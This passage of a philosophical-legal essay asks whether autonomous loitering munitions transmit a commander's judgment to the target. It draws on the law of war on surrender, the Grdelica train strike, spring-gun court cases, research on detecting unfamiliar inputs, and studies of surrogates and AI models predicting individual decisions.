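Alternatively, the weapon itself might cancel the attack. A defender can point out that Article 57 requires a certain analysis but does not require a human to perform it. If engineers gave the munition a camera and trained it to recognise schools, it could call off an attack when it detected one. But it could do this only for the exceptions that somebody had given it, so it would not help with the flood.

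Article 41 protects people who are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight. They qualify if they are in the enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or are unconscious or too badly hurt to defend themselves, as long as they do nothing hostile and don't try to escape. The article forbids attacks on anyone who is recognised, or who "in the circumstances, should be recognized", as hors de combat, so an attacker can't avoid the rule by refusing to look.

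Wood says that how much an attacker should be able to see depends on where the attacker is. A soldier clearing a trench can see that the man in front of him has lost a leg and dropped his rifle. A pilot or an artillery crew usually can't, and the law does not expect them to. Wood relies on a principle from one of the trials of German generals after the Second World War, that one should judge commanders by the information reasonably available to them when they acted. By that standard, the commander of the radar hunt may well have done nothing unlawful when the munition kills the crew by the bridge.

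Purves and his co-authors accept much of this, although they oppose autonomous weapons. They note that accepted practices such as bombing often give people no chance to surrender, and that bombers need not stop whenever somebody gets hurt.

This is a good reply to the claim that autonomous weapons are uniquely bad at sparing people who surrender, but it does much less to support the transmission claim. If a man raises his hands under a falling bomb, the pilot's judgment doesn't reach him either, so the comparison shows only that the munition and the bomb fail in the same way. The bomb also leaves far less time for that failure to happen, since an unguided bomb takes about half a minute to fall from 4,500 metres.

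### How to surrender to a munition

*Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow 2015) makes a similar point about time with two naval examples. A torpedo may run for up to forty minutes before it hits a warship. If the warship surrenders in that time and the torpedo sinks it, that is a tragedy but not a war crime, because somebody checked at launch that the ship was still fighting. Sparrow says such a weapon is on a tight leash. An underwater drone that hunts all military ships across a wide area is on a long leash, and no human has checked whether the ship it finds has surrendered. The radar hunter is also on a long leash.

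Sparrow suggests two reasons why using a munition that cannot recognise surrender might be wrong even if it rarely hits anyone who has surrendered. First, the duty to take precautions may be owed to each person attacked, and a low average risk doesn't show that anyone took precautions for a particular person. Second, sending such a munition looks uncomfortably like ordering that no quarter be given, which the law forbids. He concedes that the commander need not intend to deny quarter, and may well wish that the weapon could recognise surrender.

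In 2015 Sparrow expected that building a weapon able to recognise surrender would be difficult for decades. People who surrender intend to stop fighting and intend the enemy to recognise this, and the signals vary between armies and types of unit. The weapon would also need to detect fake surrenders, or crews would put up their hands whenever it appeared and go back to work when it left. Wood replies that the law requires a clear expression of surrender, so nobody has to infer intentions. Machines can recognise people who lay down their weapons and raise their hands, and some systems already do. I think Wood is right about clear gestures in good view, though faked surrenders remain a problem, as they are for soldiers.

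Sparrow considers giving military units electronic beacons with which to signal surrender. Radar crews could get the same protection more easily by switching off their radar, because the munition responds only to the radar's signal. Silence would not prove that they had surrendered, since crews also stop transmitting to lie in wait, but the munition would not attack them in either case.

This doesn't help people who are too badly hurt to reach the switch. Suppose a mortar bomb knocks the three crew members unconscious and the radar goes on transmitting. As Sparrow notes in *Robots and respect*, a gravely wounded soldier may look to a computer like one lying in ambush, and a warship whose crew are struggling to keep it afloat may look like one that is ready to fight. Article 41 protects these people as fully as those who surrender, but they can't signal to anyone.

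### The train at Grdelica

People who watch their weapons all the way to the target can also fail to react to new facts. On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an aircraft launched two guided bombs at a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia. Both hit a passenger train crossing the bridge. At least ten people died, according to a committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY).

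A member of the aircrew guided the bombs while watching a small screen in the cockpit. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said that this person was concentrating on the aim point and saw the train less than a second before the first bomb hit, too late to divert the bomb. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who studied the cockpit video, thought there had been considerably more time. The committee concluded that even if Wenz was right, the person guiding the bomb probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react, in a fast aircraft and with other things to do.

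The first bomb supports the defenders. A person guided it and, if Clark's account is right, did not want to hit a train. The judgment that one should not bomb passengers still did not reach the target. Planners could have foreseen a train on a railway bridge, but nothing in the plan for the first bomb dealt with it.

The second bomb is more troubling because the person guiding it knew by then that there was a train on the bridge. The bridge was still standing, so the crew came round again and aimed at the other end. Smoke and cloud hid the view, and the train had slid forward into the path of the bomb. The committee's members disagreed about whether this attack was reckless but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate it. Amnesty International's *“Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) criticised NATO for not suspending the attack once it was evident that the first bomb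 had struck civilians.

An autonomous weapon ordered to destroy the bridge would presumably also have attacked again, unless someone had instructed it to stop if a train was present. The aircrew could have stopped without such an instruction, which is why the committee could disagree about their decision to attack again. Critics are right to value this ability, but Grdelica is weak evidence that people use it well.

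### Asking, or holding fire

Unlike the bombs at Grdelica, a loitering munition can circle while someone considers whether to strike. Engineers could program it to send the commander a picture whenever a case looks unusual, or to hold its fire if it has no radio link.

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow doubts that a machine without moral understanding could tell when to refer a decision to a human. He gives a simpler reason for doubt in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*. Unless the weapon refers every attack to a human first, it will not refer one where it has failed to detect a surrender.

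The best answer is still a cautious default, under which the weapon attacks only what closely resembles the cases people have approved. This takes no more moral insight than a bank's computer needs to block a card suddenly used abroad. The law of war already has a similar rule, which requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt. Hart also offers some support, since he thought people can safely make a rule against killing in advance because very few facts outweigh the importance of protecting life. By the same reasoning, a rule that requires killing is risky to fix in advance, because so many facts can make it wrong.

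For this to work, the weapon must be able to tell that something is unfamiliar, which is difficult. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic flaw in the usual methods. A classifier trained to tell cars from trucks learns only the features that separate them. Given a picture of a dog, it may confidently answer "truck", because its training didn't require it to learn what dogs look like. Its confidence measures only how much higher one label scores than the others, so it can be high even when none of them is right.

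Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers at a setting that accepted 95% of familiar images. Methods that rely on the classifier's confidence also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images. If munitions with those error rates encountered 100 ordinary radars and ten objects unlike anything in their training, they would attack 95 of the radars and about six of the unfamiliar objects. Sparing about four of the ten is a weak safeguard. The tests used ordinary photographs, so the figures for a weapon could be better or worse.

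Engineers might instead train the classifier with an extra category for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a network that recognised keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. It correctly set aside bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed with hamsters and mice, which have more in common with keyboards and porcupines. The extra category therefore works best for things similar to the examples engineers thought to include. It might help with surrender, since engineers can collect pictures of people surrendering, but it is much less likely to help with something nobody has thought of.

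Larger models do better, but progress is slow on unfamiliar things that closely resemble familiar ones. These matter most for a weapon, since a civilian radar can look much like a military one. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, found that more powerful image models can make this problem worse. Their method checks whether there is enough evidence for the particular class the model has chosen, rather than whether a score is high enough overall. On pictures of birds, aircraft and other objects, it substantially reduced the number of unfamiliar things that the model confidently accepted as familiar.

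*JointHRRP-Net* (2026) describes a radar target-recognition system that distinguished known from unknown targets well, even under heavy jamming. However, *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes a trade-off between catching slightly unfamiliar inputs and catching very unfamiliar ones. It also cites proofs that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably in every setting without assumptions about what they will be like.

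Even if engineers solved all this and gave the munition a camera and a perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes, it would still make two kinds of error. It would flag some scenes that look strange but aren't morally different, and miss some that are morally different but look familiar.

| | The scene looks familiar | The scene looks unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| The commander's judgment fits | A radar on a military base: the munition attacks | A radar under a new kind of camouflage net: it holds fire needlessly |
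| The commander's judgment doesn't fit | The radar directing the flood rescue: it attacks | A radar among the tents of displaced families: it holds fire |

Sparrow is therefore wrong if he means that a machine without moral understanding can never stop when it should, because it can stop at the tents. But he is right about the radar on the hill. Its crew now have a different reason for using it, which a picture doesn't show because the radar looks exactly as it did in the morning. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* similarly calls for detection at several levels, including how others behave and what is happening in the wider environment. A munition that monitored the enemy's radio traffic might detect the rescue, but somebody would first have to think of having it do so, and then decide how it should respond to what it picked up.

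Holding fire also carries risks. If the munition spares a radar because it is covered by a new camouflage net, that radar may help shoot down a helicopter full of wounded soldiers. Once enemy crews learn that the munition avoids anything unfamiliar, they will try to make their equipment look unfamiliar, and using an odd paint job to do so is legal, unlike faking a surrender.

Reversing the default would be safer for surprises like the flood, so that the munition flies home unless it receives a signal to continue every half hour. The commander would not have to foresee the flood, only hear about it and stop sending the signal. The munition could still attack in the half hour after the last signal, and the enemy could end the hunt by jamming. Armies that want autonomous weapons because they can operate despite jamming are unlikely to accept that.

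## Acting as the commander would have decided

A weapon that cannot ask for instructions might still do what the commander would have told it to do. This is probably the best way to defend the fourth premise, which requires the commander's judgment to fit the person and circumstances the weapon encounters when it strikes. The change in facts since 09:00 wouldn't matter as long as the weapon responded to the new facts as the commander would have.

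### One strike or the whole mission

Under this counterfactual test, a weapon transmits its commander's judgment if it does what the commander would have decided if present and informed. Write *f* for the facts at the target, *W(f)* for what the weapon does when it meets them, and *D(f)* for what the commander would decide if present and aware of them. The test has a weak and a strict version:

- For one strike, *W(f) = D(f)* on the facts the weapon actually meets.
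- For the whole mission, *W(f) = D(f)* on every set of facts the weapon might plausibly meet.

The radar-hunting munition passes the one-strike version whenever it dives at a radar on a military base, even though it would also have dived at a radar on a school. Defenders therefore need the whole-mission version. This version resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, but it concerns the commander's decisions rather than the commander's reasons.

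It also has to be clear whether *D* describes the commander before launch or later. Suppose an enemy missile kills the commander's brother at noon, and by 14:40 the commander would order strikes they would have refused that morning. Defenders claim that a judgment made before launch reaches the target, so they should presumably apply the commander's values from the morning to the facts of the afternoon.

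Hospitals use a similar test for patients who can no longer decide for themselves. Under the standard of "substituted judgment", a relative or other surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits the standard into a counterfactual question about what the patient would have decided and a normative claim that following that decision is right. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* notes that people often see the standard as a way to respect the patient's former autonomy.

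That justification doesn't extend to the radar hunt, because a commander decides about other people. As with tracking, a callous commander's weapon passes the test by behaving callously. Defenders of the transmission claim can accept this, because the claim is about whose judgment reaches the target, not whether that judgment is good.

### Aristotle's absent lawgiver

The idea goes back at least to Aristotle. In the chapter *Of equity* of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observes that laws have to be general, although on some matters no general statement is correct. Lawgivers therefore write laws that fit most cases, knowing that they will sometimes be wrong. When an exception arises, he says, it is right to correct the law "just as the lawgiver himself would do if he were present", by adding what the lawgiver would have included if he had thought of the case. Aristotle calls this correction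 equity and ranks it above strict legal justice.

Aristotle attributes the gap in the law to the variety of human affairs and doesn't blame the law or the lawgiver. Similarly, a commander who set sensible parameters shouldn't be blamed for carelessness if an unforeseen event, such as a dam bursting, makes them unsuitable.

But a commander who was present can reach a different decision from one who had thought of the case beforehand. A commander watching the flood rescue could wait until 15:30, see whether the last villagers were off their roofs, and then decide. A commander who had thought of floods at 09:00 would have needed a rule for all floods. They might have told the munition to spare any radar directing a rescue, or refused that exception because the enemy could stage rescues to protect its radars. If the two decisions differ, the test doesn't specify which one the weapon should follow.

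Aristotle ends the chapter by describing the equitable man, who does not insist on his rights when that would harm others and will take less than his due even when the law is on his side. So applying the lawgiver's wishes to a new case also takes a person of a certain character. The lawgiver relies on that person's judgment to work out what the law was for and whether the case is really an exception.

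A helicopter crew could provide this help, and the officers near Kafr Qasim could have done so if they had received a better order. When a munition is alone over the target, only its software can provide it. If the software does, it has to interpret its instructions, as it would an order in ordinary language. Defenders who rely on this repair the fourth premise but weaken the third.

Aristotle likens a decree for a special case to the flexible lead rule that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of each stone. A defender might argue that a sufficiently sensitive weapon could likewise fit each case without making any choices. However, the lead rule only copied the stone's shape, and a mason then decided how to cut or place the stone. A munition's sensors can similarly copy the scene, but someone or something still has to determine what to do about it.

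Aristotle's equitable man, who corrects the rule only by taking less than it allows him, suggests a safer design. Engineers could let the software cancel strikes based on its guess about what the commander would have decided, but never add any. This is similar to a weapon that can narrow its parameters but not widen them.

### Guns that fired for absent owners

Courts have long dealt with weapons that people leave behind to act for them. English landowners used to guard their property with spring guns, which fired when an intruder touched a wire. In 1820 an English court held that a trespasser who knew there were spring guns in a wood could not sue when one injured him. According to the Supreme Court of California in *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the public outcry led to a statute seven years later. The statute made it a crime to set such a gun with intent to cause grievous bodily harm, except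 inside a house at night to protect it.

Quimbee's *Bird v. Holbrook* describes a shooting from before the statute. Holbrook set a spring gun in his walled garden, a mile from his home, after thieves stole valuable tulips from it. He posted no notice. Bird, who was nineteen, went in to catch an escaped peafowl and set off the gun. The court found for Bird in 1828. *Bird v Holbrook* quotes one of the judges, Burrough, who reasoned that Holbrook would have had no right even to detain Bird if he had been present, and that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly".

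The best-known American case, Katko v. Briney, began in a boarded-up farmhouse in Iowa. After years of break-ins, Edward and Bertha Briney tied a shotgun to a bed and, according to Casebriefs, ran a wire from its trigger to the doorknob. They aimed it low, at Bertha's suggestion. In July 1967 Marvin Katko came in to steal old bottles and jars, and the gun shot away part of his leg. A jury awarded him $30,000, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award in 1971. An owner may not use a device to do what he could not lawfully do in person, and the Brineys could not lawfully have shot a man to protect an empty house.

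In both cases the courts considered whether the owner *could* lawfully have fired, while the counterfactual test is about whether the owner *would* have. Years later someone asked Edward Briney whether he would do anything differently, and he said he would have aimed the gun a few feet higher. He might well have fired if he had been in the room. If so, the shotgun passed the counterfactual test, but the shooting was still unlawful.

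Don Ceballos tried to use the rule in his defence. Someone had stolen tools from his home in San Anselmo, California, and in May 1970 he found pry marks on his garage door. He mounted a loaded pistol inside and wired it to fire when the door opened. Two days later, while he was out, two unarmed boys aged fifteen and sixteen came back to the garage. The older boy, Stephen, forced the lock and pulled the door open, and the pistol shot him in the face. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon.

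On appeal, Ceballos argued that he would have been justified in shooting a burglar if he had been there, and that he could do indirectly what he could do directly. Several American courts had accepted an exception of this kind. The Supreme Court of California refused to adopt it in criminal cases.

Its first reason was that an owner's guilt would depend on "fortuitous results", a phrase it took from a commentary on the Model Penal Code. The same gun on the same door may shoot a murderer or a firefighter. Under the exception, the owner would be innocent in the first case and guilty in the second, although he had done the same thing in both. The exception therefore gave people no workable standard for deciding whether to set a gun.

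The court's other reason was that there is always a chance a person on the spot will realise that deadly force isn't necessary, whereas mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion". They endanger children, firefighters and police officers as well as burglars.

Ceballos would have lost even under the exception, because nobody was in the building for the boys to threaten. He cited the case of a café owner who hid inside, shot a burglar and was held justified, but the court distinguished it partly because the café owner had been there. An owner's presence therefore changes the facts as well as who decides. Similarly, if the commander of the radar hunt stood next to a radar, its crew could surrender to the commander or shoot the commander. So the counterfactual test should probably imagine a commander who can see everything but isn't at the scene.

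Ceballos also claimed that he could have shot Stephen in order to arrest him. The court replied that this defence protects only people who are trying to make an arrest, and that he had set the gun to protect his property, so he could not rely on a reason he had never acted on. Defenders have a similar difficulty with the right-reasons objection. Suppose that, unknown to the commander, the radar by the bridge is guiding missiles at an airliner. The commander would have destroyed the radar for that reason, but that was not why they launched the munition.

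### If the gun could recognise a firefighter

*The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) uses the Iowa case as a starting point for thinking about robots that guard property. The comparison has limits because a spring gun responds only to a pull on a wire. A robot that could recognise children and firefighters would avoid much of the danger that worried the California court.

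Better recognition also reduces the role of luck. A spring gun shoots whoever opens the door, but when a weapon behaves differently towards different people, more of the outcome depends on how its makers and users prepared it. The court's complaint about fortuitous results is a strong objection to the one-strike version of the counterfactual test, but it would not apply to a weapon that passed the whole-mission version perfectly.

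The spring-gun cases are also about protecting property in peacetime, where the law rarely permits killing. The law of war allows soldiers to attack enemy combatants without warning, and even to use some mines, within limits. Katko's case therefore doesn't show that the radar hunt is unlawful.

The point about realising the truth is harder to answer. A guard robot that recognises firefighters may still shoot a neighbour who smelled gas and broke in. The owner would have understood once she explained herself. To pass the whole-mission version, the robot would need not only to recognise people but also to predict well what its owner would decide after hearing her explanation.

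### How well relatives predict patients' choices

Medicine provides the most evidence about predicting what someone else would decide. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises their 2006 review of 16 studies. Researchers asked patients whether they would want treatments in hypothetical situations, such as resuscitation after months in a coma, and separately asked their surrogates to predict the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired responses, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

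Surrogates whom the patients had chosen predicted their wishes no better than next of kin appointed by law. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help either, although later evidence is more mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median accuracy of 71% and a range of 33% to 100%, and includes studies in which prior discussion was associated with more accurate predictions.

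Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a crude rule based on what most Americans say they want. Using only the patient's prognosis, it predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates, who had known the patients for years, were right 78.4% of the time.

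High accuracy can also come from easy questions. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatment for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger could have scored higher by always answering yes.

Statisticians correct for this with kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

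*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was only 0.18 for the clot-dissolving drug and as low as −0.02 in the study's other scenarios.

The munition can get a high agreement score the same way. If the commander would want to strike nine out of ten radars that match the target profile, a munition that strikes all of them agrees with the commander 90% of the time, but its kappa is zero because it never distinguishes the radars the commander would spare.

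Commanders may be easier to predict than patients because they share training, doctrine and law, and many of their decisions leave little room for personal taste. But people change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their treatment preferences unpredictably. If commanders do this too, a prediction based on even a perfect record of their preferences in the morning will sometimes be wrong by the afternoon.

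### Matching a machine to a medic

The American military research agency DARPA has tried to match machine decisions to those of particular people. Its In the Moment programme began with battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. DARPA (2022) said that experts often disagree about hard cases, so there is no agreed right answer to test an algorithm against. The programme instead measures attributes that affect how a person decides, and adjusts the algorithm to match them.

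*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which a language model chooses which of two patients to treat first, and the one with the more serious injuries is a thief. Without adjustment, the model chooses the thief because of the injuries. When the researchers align it to "moral desert", the idea that patients' conduct should affect their priority, it chooses the other patient on the same facts.

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues measured how far each of 64 military medical staff favoured patients who were not to blame for the situation, favoured their own unit, protected themselves, and searched for more casualties instead of staying with the current ones. The participants then saw decisions by AI systems that resembled their own to different degrees. When they had to choose between an aligned system and an unadjusted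 one, they preferred to delegate to the aligned one 85% of the time. The measured attributes also predicted how people behaved in a more realistic virtual-reality exercise, which suggests that the attributes are stable.

These results are encouraging, but the 85% figure comes from participants choosing which of two systems they would rather trust, not from how often the system made the choice the medic would have made. Turek (2024), the programme's manager, defines trust here as willingness to delegate. The correlation between alignment and trust ratings was also weak, at 0.22 to 0.23, so alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust.

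British researchers ran related trials in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* says that medics reviewed the decisions of another "medic", chose whether to delegate to it, and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Their opinions of AI therefore could not affect their answers. But the trials tested whether medics would delegate a decision, and someone may be willing to delegate to a system whose decisions would sometimes disappoint them.

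The programme is also moving away from constant supervision. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the contractors, says that a second phase started in April 2025 and aims at "human-off-the-loop delegation", including in cybersecurity. Triage and cybersecurity differ a good deal from targeting, but the method could apply there too. Researchers could measure how much risk to bystanders a commander accepts and set a munition to match.

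### Predicting one person's moral choices

A more direct test is to show a model some of a person's moral decisions and see whether it can predict the rest. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) did this with data from 132 people. Each had made 40 choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney, based on facts such as the patients' age, drinking and number of dependants. The researchers gave language models 20 of a person's choices and asked them to predict the other 20. For comparison, they fitted two small statistical models to the same 20 choices from each person.

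| Predictor | Correct when people had to pick a patient | Correct when people could also be undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Eight language models, shown 20 choices | 51–64% | 43–54% |
| Decision tree fitted to the person | 77% | 71% |
| Small neural network fitted to the person | 82% | 76% |

Most of the language models gained little from the examples, and some did worse, including GPT-4o, which fell from 60.5% to 57.2%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do much better. The small fitted models are more informative because they show that 20 choices are enough to predict a person's next choice about four times in five.

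Other studies from the period also found that models could produce plausible answers without capturing the person. In one experiment in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), models that imitated individual consumers predicted less than 60% of their choices. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of people's answers to personality questionnaires. It found that a low average error did not prove that a model had captured the individual, since the model could achieve it by staying close to what most people say, which was also the problem in the stroke study. Neither study concerned moral choices.

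Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) report a better result in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*. They built an AI agent to speak for people about their future medical care, and participants agreed with it 86.7% of the time. This figure may overstate how well the agent predicted their answers, because it is easier to agree with an answer offered on your behalf than to reach the same answer independently.

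Models may also be least reliable in borderline cases, where prediction matters most. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that models assigned blame differently when the researchers changed a story's point of view or asked for the verdict before the explanation, although the moral facts stayed the same. These shifts in blame were concentrated in borderline cases.

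An overall accuracy figure would hide such a weakness. Suppose a munition encounters 100 radars, of which 90 are obvious cases and ten are contested. It predicts the commander's decision correctly 99% of the time in the obvious cases and 82% of the time, like the best kidney model, in the contested ones. On average it will make 2.7 mistakes, so its overall accuracy will be 97.3%, but two thirds of the mistakes will be in the ten contested cases.

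The commander's decision in the flood is even harder to predict. Every kidney choice involved the same few facts about the patients, so a person's first 20 choices showed how they weighed those facts. But if the commander has never had to weigh an enemy rescue against their own wounded, no record of their earlier decisions shows how they would do it.

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), the philosopher Beatrice Marchegiani uses this difficulty to pose a dilemma for software that predicts individual patients' wishes from their digital records. Marchegiani argues that if the records show what a patient wanted, people can read them directly and don't need the software, and that if they don't, the software can at best rely on what similar people want, so its answer will only sound personal.

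The first half of the dilemma is weaker for a munition, because nobody at the target can read the commander's records, so software that applies them at 14:40 might be very useful. The kidney study also suggests a middle ground, in which evidence about some cases supports predictions about similar ones that the person has never considered. But the second half of the dilemma applies almost exactly to the flood. The software could predict what a typical commander would do, but the munition would then carry, at most, the judgment of typical commanders.

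### A judgment that nobody made

Suppose these problems disappear, and software matches the commander's decisions every time anyone checks. At 14:40, before the commander has heard about the flood, the software correctly predicts that the commander would let the rescue finish, so the munition circles instead of striking.

Critics can object that a correct prediction of a judgment is not a judgment anyone made. If a court cancelled a trial because software predicted with near certainty that the jury would convict, the defendant could reasonably complain even if the prediction was right, because no jury had considered the evidence or reached a verdict. Similarly, nobody has yet compared the villagers' safety with that of the wounded soldiers.

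This objection is weaker when the commander already has a settled view, as with the busload of children beside the radar. It is much stronger in the flood case. On Hart's account, the commander's aims there are unsettled, and *D(f)* may have no definite value for the software to predict.

Defenders can reasonably reply that the commander endorsed the method in advance. A commander might spend a week going through 200 simulated strikes, comparing their own decisions with the software's and having engineers correct it where the two differ, before approving it for the mission. People can adopt decisions they don't make themselves, as shareholders do when they let someone else vote for them. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that patients could say in an advance directive whether they would prefer a surrogate or a statistical predictor. A patient who chose the predictor would have little reason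 to object that it wasn't a person.

This preparation, like the simulations Devitt proposes, would strengthen the first premise. If a case closely resembled one of the 200, it would be pedantic to insist that the commander had not judged it.

But the commander's endorsement also covers the software's mistakes, since they approve it knowing that it will sometimes predict their decisions wrongly. If approval were enough to make its output the commander's judgment, then a strike the commander would have forbidden would also carry their judgment, which the counterfactual test rules out. Defenders would therefore have to say that transmission requires both approval and a correct prediction.

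This combined version is the most plausible, and it works well for routine matters. A manager who lets software answer her email in her style can fairly call the replies hers if she approved the arrangement and would have written the same thing. But if the software dismissed an employee, having correctly predicted that she would do so, he could still say that she never decided to dismiss him. Deciding to attack a radar during a flood rescue seems closer to the dismissal than to the routine email.

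Shalowitz and colleagues leave open whether it matters more what treatment decision is made or who makes it. The driver of a water truck would presumably care most about whether the munition spared the truck. For that reason, an accurate predictor of the commander's decisions could be well worth having, whether or not it transmits anyone's judgment.
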